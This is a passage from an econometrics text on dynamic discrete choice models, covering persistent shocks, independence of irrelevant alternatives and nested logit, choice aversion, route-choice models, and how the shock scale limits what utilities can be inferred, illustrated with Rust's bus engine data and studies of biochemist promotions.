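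Norets tested how much persistence in the shocks matters in *Implementation of Bayesian Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2009). He simulated replacement decisions with ρ = 0.85, then estimated both the dynamic logit and the model with persistent shocks. He also applied the persistent model to the real 1975 buses, for which Rust's estimates provide the comparison with independent shocks. Costs in the table are in units of utility, and running costs are per 5,000-mile bin. The last row gives the range across five of Norets's runs.

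| Data and model | Replacement cost | Running cost per bin | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, true values | 10 | 0.0030 | 0.85 |
| Simulated data, dynamic logit | 3.14 | 0.0009 | 0 (assumed) |
| Simulated data, persistent shocks | 10.73 | 0.0028 | 0.84 |
| 1975 buses, dynamic logit (Rust) | 10.08 | 0.0023 | 0 (assumed) |
| 1975 buses, persistent shocks (Norets) | 9.6 to 11.3 | 0.0022 to 0.0029 | −0.18 to 0.15 |

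In the simulated data, the dynamic logit estimates both costs at less than a third of their true values. One reason is that the effects of a bad shock to an engine last longer than the model allows. With ρ = 0.85, a shock that costs 1 this month is expected to cost 0.85 next month and 0.72 the month after. If the owner kept the engine for good and barely discounted the future, the expected total would approach 6.7. Owners therefore replace engines after fairly small bad shocks, and the dynamic logit fits this behavior with a low estimate of the replacement cost.

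The dynamic logit predicts behaviour wrongly, even though the ratio between the two costs is within 4 per cent of the truth and the mistake therefore resembles a change of units. Norets found that it understated replacement at low mileage and considerably overstated it at high mileage. Its replacement curve rose steadily, whereas the persistent model's curve fell at first. When he simulated data without memory, the two models gave nearly the same curve, so the assumed normal shape of the shocks was not the cause. His priors for the two costs were centred on the true values, which favours the persistent model but makes the dynamic logit's error more striking.

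Allowing persistence changes little for the real buses. Norets concludes, as Rust did, that evidence of serial correlation is weak. But Rust's test had not rejected independence for this group of buses, and the data included only 33 replacements. Norets did not re-estimate the newer buses, where Rust had found a problem.

### Conclusions without a full model of persistence

Persistent shocks make the observed state misleading. For example, an engine may have high mileage because it is good. In *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Dynamic Models*, Berry and Compiani (2023) address this problem with an instrument, a variable that affected past choices but is unrelated to the unobserved shocks. A temporary rise in engine prices five years ago could qualify. Some engines would be older today simply because Zurcher postponed replacing them, and comparing these with other engines would show the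 effect of age without the bias that arises because good engines are kept longer.

The method first finds the decision rules compatible with the data and with an instrument unrelated to the shocks, then finds the payoffs that would make those rules optimal. This usually gives an identified set, a range of parameter values that fit equally well, and the range may be wide. A researcher also needs a believable instrument, and past choices are a poor candidate. Bruneel-Zupanc uses last year's work status to separate the effects of working and of taste on consumption, but notes that this fails if taste shocks are correlated over time, because last year's taste would have influenced last year's work status.

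Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, measures how far a conclusion could move if the unobserved variable persisted differently than assumed. The researcher starts with a reference process, typically of the kind Norets used, and considers all processes within a chosen statistical distance of it. Each must leave the variable's long-run distribution unchanged, so that only the pattern of persistence varies. Earlier sensitivity analyses had varied the distribution and kept independence over time. The parameters must still match the data, and values must still satisfy the Bellman equation. Within these limits, Chen finds the highest and lowest values of one quantity of interest, such as an elasticity. Increasing the distance until these bounds stop moving gives the largest possible error.

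One application is to demand for new cars in Britain, France and Germany. The unobserved variable is the appeal of buying a car now, which depends partly on product features missing from the data. Buyers who expect better cars next year may wait. Estimates of how demand responds to price were fairly robust, deviating from the reference estimate by at most 6 per cent in France and 15 per cent in Germany. The benefit to consumers of an extra $3,000 subsidy for electric cars was less certain. It could differ from the reference estimate by about 25 per cent in Britain and France, and by 103 per cent in Germany. The German deviation must be upward because even the lowest figure was positive, at $309 million, so the true benefit could be about double the reference estimate.

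Chen also studied New York taxi drivers, with an unobserved market-wide shock to the supply of drivers. The Frisch elasticity, which measures how much more people work when pay rises temporarily, could differ from the reference estimate by up to 77 per cent for weekday drivers and 43 per cent for weekend drivers.

In both applications the reference model already includes persistence, so these figures measure the effect of getting the form of that persistence wrong, not the error from assuming independence when shocks persist. That error might be larger. The figures are also worst cases, and Chen does not claim that the processes behind them are likely.

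### When observed states and a few types are enough

Researchers can reasonably defend conditional independence because it only concerns what remains after the model accounts for the observed state and any types. Bruneel-Zupanc makes this argument for his own model, noting that types "reintroduce time-dependence" and weaken the effect of the assumption. The lasting talents in Keane and Wolpin's career model have the same effect.

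This defence is most credible when the main unobserved differences are permanent over the data period, such as the talents of adult workers or the locations of shops. It also requires repeated choices by the same people, since a single choice reveals little about anyone's type. The observed state should also include most of what the decision-maker knows. Rust's repair diaries listed the components replaced at each visit, so he could have added recent repairs to the state to capture some of what the mechanics knew, although the model would have taken longer to solve. A researcher can check whether past choices still predict current ones within types, and whether adding another type changes the counterfactual.

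The defence is weaker when the unobserved condition changes during the sample period, as health or an engine's state of repair often does. A model with a few permanent types may still fit the observed choices well, but it misrepresents what people expect. A healthy worker in the model knows she will always be of the healthy type, so she has no reason to save or keep her insurance in case her health gets worse in ways the researcher does not observe. If the counterfactual is a cut in disability benefits, the model will leave out part of what those benefits are worth to her.

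## Gumbel shocks that are independent across actions

The dynamic logit restricts how shocks are related across actions as well as over time. In any given month, Zurcher's shocks to keeping and replacing an engine must be independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution. Researchers usually assume independence and the Gumbel shape together, but the two assumptions have different consequences, and independence causes most of the problems.

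### Independence, equal spread and the Gumbel shape

Independence means that the shock to one action carries no information about the shock to another. The common scale σ gives every shock the same variance, π²σ²/6. Neither property requires a Gumbel distribution, since normal shocks can also be independent and have equal variance.

The equal-variance assumption matters once there are three or more actions. Suppose three actions have the same conditional value, but the shock to one is symmetric and far more spread out than the shocks to the other two. In most months that action is either much better or much worse than the rest, so the person picks it almost half the time and each of the others about a quarter. A researcher who assumes equal spread will conclude that the volatile action has a higher conditional value, by about 0.69σ.

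The Gumbel shape determines how quickly bad choices become rare as they get worse. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks of equal scale σ follows a logistic distribution, so once one of two actions is well behind, each further σ of disadvantage divides its probability by about 2.7. With normal shocks of the same variance, the probability falls faster. At a gap of 4σ, the worse action's probability is 1.8 per cent under the logit formula and 1.4 per cent with normal shocks. At 8σ, the probabilities are 0.034 per cent and 0.0005 per cent.

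With either shape, even a terrible action has some probability of being chosen. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) repeats a standard defence, that no data can distinguish a zero probability from a very small one. This defence is weaker for long menus. If one option is 7 units better than each of 1,000 others, the logit formula gives a 48 per cent chance that the person picks one of the worse options. With normal shocks of the same variance, the chance is below 6 per cent.

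### A second supplier

The logit formula has the same denominator for every action in a given state, so the denominator cancels from the ratio of two choice probabilities:

$$\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=\exp\left[\frac{v(x,a)-v(x,b)}{\sigma}\right]$$

No third action appears on the right-hand side, so the odds between two actions do not depend on which other actions are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) describes it as convenient for estimation but unrealistic in some applications.

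Suppose that at some mileage Zurcher is equally likely to keep or replace an engine. For one month only, a second supplier offers the same engine at the same price. All three actions have the same conditional value, so each has probability 1/3, and the probability of replacement rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Whether this is reasonable depends on what the shocks represent. If replacement is unattractive this month because the service bays are full, it is equally unattractive with either supplier, so Zurcher should still keep the engine half the time and use each supplier a quarter of the time. If the suppliers have separate delays and discounts, a second supplier gives him another chance of a good deal, and he should replace somewhat more often. The dynamic logit assumes that all the unobserved factors are independent between the two suppliers.

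Any continuous distribution would give the same figure of 2/3, because three independent draws from it are equally likely to be the highest. The shape of the distribution matters when the conditional values differ, but often only a little. If Zurcher replaces an engine 7 per cent of the time with one supplier, adding a second supplier raises this to 13.1 per cent with Gumbel shocks and to about 12.0 per cent with normal ones.

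Independence also makes the inferred utilities depend on how the researcher lists the actions. Suppose the two suppliers share their shocks, and Zurcher keeps half of his engines and replaces a quarter from each supplier. A researcher who treats replacement as one action infers that keeping and replacing are equally good. One who lists the suppliers separately infers that keeping is better than buying from either supplier by ln 2, or 0.69 shock units. If one supplier then closes for a month, the second researcher predicts that the share of engines replaced will fall from a half to a third, but it will stay at a half.

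### Menu changes that last

In a dynamic model, the odds between two actions depend on their conditional values, which include the value of future options. If the second supplier is available only this month, future options don't change, so the odds between keeping the engine and using the original supplier stay the same. If the second supplier will still be available next month, those odds can change.

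Adding a duplicate of an action that has probability p raises the ex-ante value of a state by ln(1 + p) when σ is 1. Suppose Zurcher knows the second supplier will be available this month and next. If he keeps the worn engine, he will face the same decision next month, when the extra supplier will be worth ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If he replaces the engine now, he will almost certainly not replace it again next month, so the extra supplier will be worth almost nothing then. With little discounting, the odds of keeping the engine against using the original supplier rise from 1 to about 1.5. Zurcher therefore keeps the engine about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when the second supplier is available for one month only.

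A permanent change of menu leaves today's odds unchanged only if it adds the same future value whichever action the person takes now. Fudenberg and Strzalecki build this into their definitions by treating an action as a pair, today's outcome and tomorrow's menu. Their version of IIA, "Stage IIA", requires the odds between two such pairs to be the same in every current menu that contains both. If tomorrow's menu changes, the pairs are different actions, so Stage IIA doesn't require the odds to stay the same.

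### The value of extra options

The log-sum formula makes a larger menu more valuable even when the extra options are copies. With σ = 1, a menu of n identical options is worth ln n more than a menu with just one of them, so a duplicate of a sole option adds 0.69 shock units each period. If the duplicate is permanent, it adds

$$\frac{\ln 2}{1-\beta}$$

to the ex-ante value, which is 69.3 shock units at β = 0.99. For comparison, the replacement cost that Rust estimated for the 1975 buses was about 10 units, so a permanent copy of the only available action would be worth about seven engine replacements.

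Normal shocks of the same variance would make the duplicate worth slightly more, 72.4 units, so this result also comes from independence. The Gumbel shape matters more for long menus. With Gumbel shocks, a hundred identical options are worth 4.6 units more than a single option, compared with 3.2 units more with normal shocks.

The value of extra options can distort inferred utilities when one action leads to a larger menu than another. Fudenberg and Strzalecki adapt a textbook example of a student who can work now and have one job available later, or go to college and then choose between two jobs. If every job is equally good and a year of college is as pleasant as a year of work, the dynamic logit predicts that about two-thirds of students will go to college. If only half of them go, a researcher using β = 0.95 will infer that students dislike college by 0.66 units relative to work. Part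 of this inferred dislike may depend only on how many kinds of job the researcher listed for graduates.

A choice between two jobs gives a graduate some protection against disliking one of them, and the model correctly counts this as a benefit. But it adds the same benefit when the two options are just different titles for identical work.

### Taste for and aversion to larger menus

Fudenberg and Strzalecki generalise the dynamic logit by subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of a future menu A. With σ = 1, the value of the menu becomes

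$$\ln\sum_{a\in A}\exp[v(a)]-\kappa\ln|A|$$

where |A| is the number of options and κ is a "choice aversion" parameter. The dynamic logit is the case κ = 0, in which every extra option is welcome, however bad. With κ = 1, a person is indifferent to a duplicate of a sole option and welcomes a different option only if she would choose it more than half the time. With κ = 0.5, the threshold is 29 per cent. The penalty could represent the effort of comparing options or the risk of picking a bad one by mistake.

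A researcher cannot learn κ from one-off choices. Once a person faces a menu, the penalty is the same whatever she picks, so her choice probabilities are logit for every κ. The researcher has to observe choices between menus, such as Fudenberg and Strzalecki's example of whether to subscribe to a magazine. A subscriber receives every issue, while other readers decide each time whether to buy. Leaving prices aside, someone who would skip a quarter of the issues without a subscription is more likely than not to subscribe if her κ is above 0.42.

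The penalty corrects the value of future duplicates, but current choices still satisfy IIA. Even with κ = 1, a second supplier who appears for one month raises the probability of replacement from 1/2 to 2/3. A researcher has to let the shocks be correlated to fix both problems.

The parameter κ also affects when people want to decide. In the dynamic logit, choosing is pleasant because the chosen action tends to have a favourable shock, so a person who discounts the future wants to choose early. With κ of 1 or more, choosing is unpleasant and she prefers to postpone it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no evidence on how common each combination of preferences is, so the case for any particular κ rested on intuition about the application.

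### Deciding early and the value of information

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, trace this odd preference to the dynamic logit's "shocks to actions", which give every action its own shock, even one that only determines tomorrow's menu. The alternative is "shocks to consumption", which apply only to what the person receives in the current period. With these, she values a future menu by what she expects to want when she chooses from it.

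In the main example, a student has offers from two PhD programmes and can choose before or after the visit days. Either way, she attends the visits and starts her studies on the same dates. With shocks to consumption, she always waits (apart from ties), since she may learn something and loses nothing by waiting. With independent shocks to actions, she commits early with probability above 1/2. She learns nothing more by waiting, because each decision has its own new shocks, which are unrelated to how much she will enjoy either programme. Committing early only lets her receive the favourable shock sooner.

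With Gumbel shocks, the preference for deciding early is slight. If the programmes are equally good and β is 0.99, the student commits early 50.2 per cent of the time, and no value of β raises this above 54.3 per cent. The more serious error is that the model predicts she gives up free information about half the time.

Frick and colleagues also show that a person with shocks to actions sometimes chooses a menu over a larger one that contains it. When the larger menu adds an option better than the one in the smaller menu, she does this more often as the spread of the shocks increases, even though a larger spread makes the larger menu more valuable. Interpreting the shocks as mistakes does not resolve the contradiction, because the person in the model counts tomorrow's shocks as real benefits when she values a menu.

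The difference also affects estimates. Consider a buyer who can consume product a now, or wait a period and then choose between a and b. If shocks attach to actions, waiting has its own shock. This added noise pushes the predicted choice probabilities towards one half, so fitting the same data requires a larger gap in value between consuming now and waiting. Frick and colleagues prove that, for a class of distributions that includes the normal, this makes the buyer seem more impatient than she is if most buyers consume now, and more patient if most wait. Suppose a is worth 1.5, b is worth 0, the shocks are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the true discount factor is 0.7. If waiting has no shock, 65 per cent of buyers consume now. A researcher who wrongly gives waiting its own shock estimates a discount factor of about 0.60.

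This criticism is weaker in the bus example, because keeping and replacing an engine both have immediate consequences that can vary from month to month. It matters more for savings, education and investment, where an action mainly affects later options. Even in such cases, shocks to actions can help explain why people in the same situation choose differently. Fudenberg and Strzalecki give the example of choosing which size of tuna can to buy for later. If nothing unobserved affected the purchase itself and buyers learned nothing about their future tastes in advance, people in the same situation would all buy the same size.

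Frick and colleagues accept that shocks to consumption give some choices zero probability, so observing even one of those choices contradicts the model. They note that using these shocks works in some applications, including a 1986 study of patent renewal, and suggest combining them with shocks to actions in others. The researcher would then estimate how much weight to give the shocks to actions.

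### Letting similar actions share shocks

Nested logit is the usual way to relax independence across actions. The researcher sorts the actions into groups, called nests, and allows the shocks within each nest to be correlated. With σ = 1, the value of a nest N is

$$I_N=\theta\ln\sum_{a\in N}\exp[v(x,a)/\theta]$$

and the probability of choosing some action in N follows the logit formula with I_N in place of a conditional value. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and the correlation between two shocks in the same nest is 1 − θ². At θ = 1 the model is the ordinary logit. As θ approaches zero, identical actions in a nest count as one.

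The table applies this to the two suppliers, with the option of keeping the engine in its own nest, and compares the result with the one from normal shocks that have the same correlation. The last column gives the value of permanently duplicating the only available option when β = 0.99.

| Correlation between the suppliers' shocks | θ | Replacement probability, nested logit | Replacement probability, normal shocks | Value of a permanent duplicate, nested logit |
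|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 58.6% | 58.0% | 34.7 |
| 0.96 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 53.2% | 13.9 |
| 1 (limit) | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

The value of a duplicate action here depends heavily on the correlation between the shocks and almost not at all on the shape of their distribution. The duplicate loses most of its value only when the correlation is very high, so a researcher who allows for only moderate correlation will still overvalue duplicates.

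Nested logit only partly relaxes IIA. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) explains that the odds between two options in the same nest still do not depend on any other option, and the odds between options in different nests do not depend on any third nest. The model treats two options as either similar or not, and the researcher has to choose the nests. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* notes that this choice is often ad hoc even though it affects the estimates.

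Nested logit belongs to the generalised extreme-value family, whose members combine Gumbel shocks with different patterns of correlation and keep closed-form choice probabilities. *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) describes several members that travel researchers use. Cross-nested logit lets an option belong to more than one nest, so a supplier could share delivery problems with one rival and a workshop with another. Paired combinatorial logit gives each pair of options its own correlation. In a dynamic model, a researcher can replace the log-sum with the corresponding formula, provided she keeps additive separability and conditional independence.

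Correlated normal shocks are more flexible still, because they allow any pattern of correlation and unequal variances. They also have thinner tails than logistic ones. The resulting model, multinomial probit, requires numerical integration, as in Keane and Wolpin's career model. *Choice probabilities and correlations in closed-form route choice models* (Tinessa, Marzano and Papola, 2021) uses it as the benchmark for closed-form models of one-off route choices. By contrast, Norets and Shimizu's mixture of Gumbel distributions changes the shape of the shock distribution but does not by itself make the shocks to similar actions correlated.

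### Routes through a road network

In route choice, correlation can matter even when no single decision involves duplicates. In a recursive logit, a traveller chooses one road link at a time. Each link has a flow payoff, usually negative because travel takes time, plus an independent Gumbel shock. The traveller also considers the value of continuing from the next junction.

The model has the form of a dynamic logit without discounting, and it implies IIA for whole routes. With σ = 1, the probability of choosing a link is the exponential of its flow payoff plus the value at its end minus the value at its start. When these probabilities are multiplied along a route, all the intermediate values cancel. The odds between two routes therefore depend only on the routes' own payoffs, even if a third route closes permanently. The cancellation works because travellers do not discount and each link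 leads to a known place. (Duplicate trajectories cause a related problem in reward learning, the inference of goals from behaviour.)

Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, use a standard example with three equally good routes. One goes left, and the other two go right and share a road until just before the destination. A recursive logit gives each route a probability of 1/3, although one would expect about half of the travellers to go left.

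Their nested recursive logit lets the scale of the shocks depend on the link the traveller has just used, so σ in the notation of the bus model becomes σ(x). The shocks at each junction are still independent Gumbel draws, so IIA still holds for the next turn. But the second fork on the right is worth less if the shocks there are small. When their scale is half that at the first junction, 41 per cent of travellers go left, and the share approaches 50 per cent as the scale approaches zero.

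In a larger example, Mai and colleagues divide six routes into two groups of three, with each group beginning with a different link. When they close a route that has 54 per cent of the traffic, the probabilities of the two remaining routes in its group rise by 151 per cent, and those of the routes in the other group rise by 93 per cent. Under the recursive logit, all five would rise by the same percentage.

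On a real road network, the nested model fitted observed routes significantly better than the recursive logit. Some improvement in fit is expected because the nested model has extra parameters. Stronger evidence is that it also predicted better in cross-validation, on trips not used to estimate it. Neither comparison tests predictions for a road closure, where the two models differ most. The nested model also takes longer to solve, because the equations for its values are no longer linear. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) lists a cross-nested version that is more flexible but even harder to compute. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (2023) applies the nested model to people who choose several items at once, treating each bundle as a route through a graph.

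*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) instead applies Fudenberg and Strzalecki's penalty at each junction. In the three-route example, κ = 1 exactly cancels the extra value of the second fork, so half the travellers go left. But the penalty depends only on the number of links leaving a junction, so it would be just as large if the two roads on the right led through completely different districts.

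### Mixed populations

Researchers often defend the logit formula by saying that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) need only hold for each person's choices in a given state. A population with different tastes can violate IIA even if every member satisfies it.

Suppose half of the superintendents in a large group replace a worn engine 10 per cent of the time and the other half 90 per cent of the time, for an average of 50 per cent. A second supplier, available for one month, raises the two rates to 18 and 95 per cent, and the average to 56 per cent. A researcher who applied the logit formula to the pooled data would have predicted 67 per cent. The increase is small because most of the new supplier's customers would have replaced their engines anyway.

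Random-coefficients logit lets tastes vary across people according to a distribution that the researcher estimates. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) derives such models from axioms about how people treat unrelated decisions, such as which milk and which soap to buy. The approach is convincing when similar options appeal to the same people for lasting reasons, and when the data show the same people choosing repeatedly or facing different menus.

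Letting tastes vary across people does not account for temporary shocks that similar actions share. A full service bay makes both suppliers unattractive to the same superintendent in the same month, whatever his usual tastes. Varied tastes also do not remove the preference for early decisions. Frick and colleagues show that a mixed population still commits early more than half the time in the PhD example, because each type does. And however much their tastes differ, all people with β = 0.99 in such a model value permanently gaining a duplicate of their only option at 69.3 times the scale of their own shocks.

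## The scale of the shocks and the units of utility

Choices alone never reveal how large the shock scale σ is. Suppose we multiply every flow payoff and every shock by the same positive number c, so that the shock scale becomes cσ. If V solved the original Bellman equation, then cV solves the new one:

$$c\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\left[\frac{c\,u(x,a)+\beta\sum_{x'}c\,V(x')\,p(x'\mid x,a)}{c\sigma}\right]=c\,V(x)$$

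With β below 1 the equation has only one solution, so cV is the new ex-ante value and every conditional value is multiplied by c. The logit formula depends only on v/σ, where c cancels, so every choice probability stays the same. The same argument applies to the static model, which has no future term. The result does not depend on the Gumbel shape, because multiplying all utilities by c never changes which action is best.

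The estimates in a dynamic logit are payoffs divided by σ, the scale of the shocks. An estimated replacement cost of 10 means that replacing an engine costs 10σ, but the estimate alone does not give that cost in dollars.

### Setting the scale to 1

The usual choice of scale, σ = 1, gives each Gumbel shock a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64, and a standard deviation of 1.28. Rust used this variance and called his choice arbitrary. The level of utility is also arbitrary, and researchers usually set it by fixing the payoff of a reference action at zero. Models of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator use the inverse of the scale, λ = 1/σ, as a rationality coefficient.

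Other scale conventions give different numbers for the same behaviour. The difference between two Gumbel shocks with σ = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.81, while a probit model of a choice between two options usually sets that standard deviation to 1. Logit coefficients are therefore 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as probit coefficients estimated from the same data, even though the underlying preferences are the same.

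Norets and Shimizu instead fix one coefficient in the flow payoff and let the scale of the shocks vary. This is also harmless, provided the researcher has the sign of that coefficient right. Because the distribution of their shocks can take many shapes, they need a common measure of spread to compare their estimates with those of the dynamic logit. They use the average contribution of shocks above the median. Matching variances instead would give somewhat different utilities without changing the fit.

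### Ratios and percentage changes

When the answer is a ratio of payoffs, setting σ to 1 is merely a choice of units. For the 1975 buses, Rust estimates a replacement cost of 10.08 and a monthly operating cost that rises by 0.0023 for each 5,000 miles on the engine. An engine with 300,000 miles on it costs 0.14 units a month more to run than a new one, so replacement costs as much as 73 months of that difference. This ratio would be the same in dollars.

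The researcher can also evaluate counterfactuals stated as percentages without knowing what a unit of utility is worth. If the company offered Zurcher 20 per cent off a replacement for one month only, the replacement cost would fall by 2.0 units, and a replacement probability of 7 per cent would rise to 36 per cent. The researcher does have to assume that the discount leaves the shocks unchanged.

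A discount of $1,500 is different, because she has to convert it into units first.

### Anchoring utility in dollars

Utilities can be converted to dollars if the value of one payoff in money is known. Zurcher gave Rust the average cost of replacing an engine, including parts and labour. Dividing that dollar figure by the estimated replacement cost in units of utility gives the dollar value of one unit, which is also σ in dollars. The table shows the results for the 1975 buses and the newer ones.

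| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, units of utility | 11.73 | 10.08 |
| Replacement cost, dollars | 9,499 | 7,513 |
| Dollars per unit (σ) | 810 | 746 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, units | 0.0048 | 0.0023 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, dollars | 3.91 | 1.71 |

(Rust himself reports $3.75 and $1.70 in the last row.) The conversion is imprecise. Within one standard error of the estimated replacement cost for the newer buses, a unit of utility is worth between about $660 and $1,040.

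Converting the estimates to dollars makes it easier to judge whether they are believable. For the newer buses, each monthly shock has a standard deviation of about $1,040, more than four times the extra monthly cost of running an engine with 300,000 miles on it. Mileage has little influence on the decision in any one month and matters mainly because the extra cost recurs. When Rust sets the discount factor to zero, the estimated monthly running cost rises by $126 for every 5,000 miles, so an engine with 300,000 miles would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a new one. Rust thought such a rapid rise implausible and took it as a reason to believe that Zurcher looks ahead.

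Using the replacement cost to convert units of utility into dollars assumes that Zurcher counts the same costs as the researcher. Replacing the engine of a 1975 bus cost $7,513, of which only $4,343 was for parts. If Zurcher regarded his mechanics' wages as a fixed cost that the company would pay anyway, a unit would be worth $431 rather than $746, and a one-month discount of $1,500 would raise a replacement probability of 7 per cent to 71 per cent rather than 36. We can't tell from the bus records which value is right. Rust notes that replacement costs had varied little, so the data contain almost no direct evidence of how Zurcher responds to price. Zurcher's estimated demand curve for engines, which runs from free parts to parts costing $12,000, relies on the model for that response.

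If prices vary, a researcher can estimate the scale from the response to them. When utility is linear in money, a one-dollar price rise lasting one month lowers the log odds of buying by 1/σ, where σ is the scale in dollars. This response is better evidence than an average cost because it shows how the decision-maker weighs a dollar.

### Two groups with different scales

Two groups of people choose between the same two options. The better option is worth 2 more than the other in both groups, but the shock scale is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The logit formula gives

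$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2/1}}=0.881\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{-2/2}}=0.731$$

as the shares who choose the better option. An analyst who sets σ = 1 for both groups infers differences of 2 and 1. She concludes that the second group cares half as much about the choice, when its members care just as much and are subject to larger unobserved influences.

Setting σ = 1 for the first group chooses the unit of utility. If we also set it to 1 for the second group, we assume that the shocks have the same scale in both groups, and the two choice shares provide no evidence for that. The same problem arises when we compare one person at two times. If a new superintendent picks the cheaper option more reliably after a year in the job, he may have come to care more about cost, or his shocks may be smaller because he has fewer distractions.

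A payment can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose everyone who picks the worse option receives a payment worth 1 unit. In the second group, 62 per cent still choose the better option, although the analyst predicted an even split because she thought the options differed by only 1 unit. The payment lowers the log odds by 1 in the first group and by 0.5 in the second, so the second group's scale is twice as large. This inference assumes the payment is worth the same to both groups, which may not hold if one group is much poorer.

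### Promotions of male and female biochemists

The best-known warning about such comparisons comes from sociology. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison 1999) analysed promotions to associate professor among 301 male and 177 female biochemists in American universities. In separate logit models, each additional published article raised the odds of promotion in a given year by 7.6 per cent for men and 3.5 per cent for women. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that departments gave women less than half as much credit as men for the same work.

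Allison pointed out that the women's coefficient might be smaller because their shocks were larger. Women in that period had more varied careers, so factors missing from the data may have affected their promotions more. A pure difference in scale would shrink all the women's coefficients by the same proportion. Under this restriction, he estimated that the standard deviation of the shocks was 35 per cent larger for women. The restricted model did not fit significantly worse than separate models for men and women (p = 0.13). He then let the effect of articles differ between the sexes while keeping the other effects equal, and the difference was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

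This procedure needs at least one effect that is truly the same in both groups. Choice researchers were already using an assumption of this kind. *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models* (Kuha and Mills, 2017) cites 1993 work by Swait and Louviere as an example of models in which all groups share the same coefficients and only the spread of the shocks may differ. Such models are useful for pooling data from several groups, but they can't be used to find out whether preferences differ between groups because they assume the preferences are the same.

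Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, showed that Allison's conclusion depends on the order of the tests. Allison first allowed the scales to differ and then found no significant difference in the effect of articles. If the effect of articles is allowed to differ first, that difference is significant and the difference in scale is not. In Williams's simulations of groups with equal scales and different coefficients, Allison's test wrongly rejected equal scales in the vast majority of cases, because the restricted model could account for the different coefficients only through a difference in scale.

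So the biochemists' data are compatible with both explanations. If men's and women's scales are equal, the adjustment hides part of a real inequality. The adjustment reduces the estimated gap in the effect of articles by 23 per cent and makes the gap statistically insignificant.

Williams recommends a wider class of models in which the spread can depend on several variables and the outcome can have more than two levels. He applied one to a survey question about working mothers, asked in 1977 and 1989, with four possible answers. A standard model estimated that strong disagreement fell by 5.0 percentage points and strong agreement rose by 7.4. Allowing the spread to vary by year and sex changed these estimates to 7.9 and a little over 4. Four levels of agreement provide information about the spread that a yes or no does not, as long as everyone draws the lines between the levels in the same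 places. But Williams also reports simulations by Keele and Park in which leaving a relevant variable out of the equation for the spread produced more bias than ignoring differences in spread altogether.

Kuha and Mills think that most sociologists need not worry about any of this. Someone who wants to know how an extra article changes a woman's chance of promotion can estimate that change without assuming a hidden "propensity for promotion" behind the decision. They examined 84 articles that cite the literature on the problem and analyse a yes-or-no outcome. None explicitly distinguished that outcome from a continuous variable behind it, and a large majority were clearly about the outcome itself.

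This is a good answer for research on outcomes, but it does not help anyone who wants to infer utilities. Kuha and Mills themselves list economists' choice models among the cases where researchers may be mainly interested in the hidden variable, here a difference in utilities. They note that in such cases, assuming equal scales, equal intercepts or one equal coefficient can fit the data equally well but give very different answers. They advise measuring the hidden variable in several ways instead of relying on a single yes-or-no measure.

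### Noisy choices or weak preferences

Scales can also differ between individuals in the same group. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues, 2010) examines the idea that much of the apparent variation in people's tastes is really variation in scale. Someone who chooses more randomly than others will seem to care less about every attribute, by the same proportion. The paper compares three models on ten data sets: one in which only scale varies, one in which tastes vary, and one in which both vary. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (Greene and Hensher, 2010) makes a similar comparison.

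The objection to this work is that choices reveal only the product of taste and 1/σ for each person. Suppose one traveller's estimated coefficients are −2 for price and 4 for comfort, and another's are −1 and 3. If σ is 1 for the first traveller and 2 for the second, the second's true coefficients are −2 and 6, so he minds the price as much as the first and likes comfort more. If his σ is instead 4/3, they are −1.33 and 4, so he likes comfort as much as the first and minds the price less. Either value of σ implies the same choices on every journey. Either also implies that he would pay 3 for a unit of comfort, compared with 2 for the first traveller, because σ cancels from the ratio of the comfort and price coefficients.

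In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose (2012) argue that when models with randomly varying scales fit better, the reason is the shape of the distributions, though researchers have read the improvement as evidence that scale varies. Multiplying a random taste by a random scale produces a more flexible distribution of coefficients, which would fit better even if everyone had the same scale.

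Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show that the estimated "scale parameter" picks up correlation between tastes from any source, not just differences in scale. For example, households that respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, which could reflect a difference in scale or a general interest in good deals. With ten attributes there are 45 correlations between pairs of tastes, but the usual version of the generalised model has a single parameter for all of them. Hess and Train recommend letting all the coefficients vary and be correlated, which allows for differences in scale without claiming to measure them.

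Information from outside the choices can help a researcher separate differences in scale from differences in taste. Hess and Rose accept models that link scale to something measured, such as the complexity of the choice task, though they warn that differences in taste can still show up as differences in scale in these models. They also think the two should be separable when the same scale affects both the choices and a second set of measurements.

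### States with different scales

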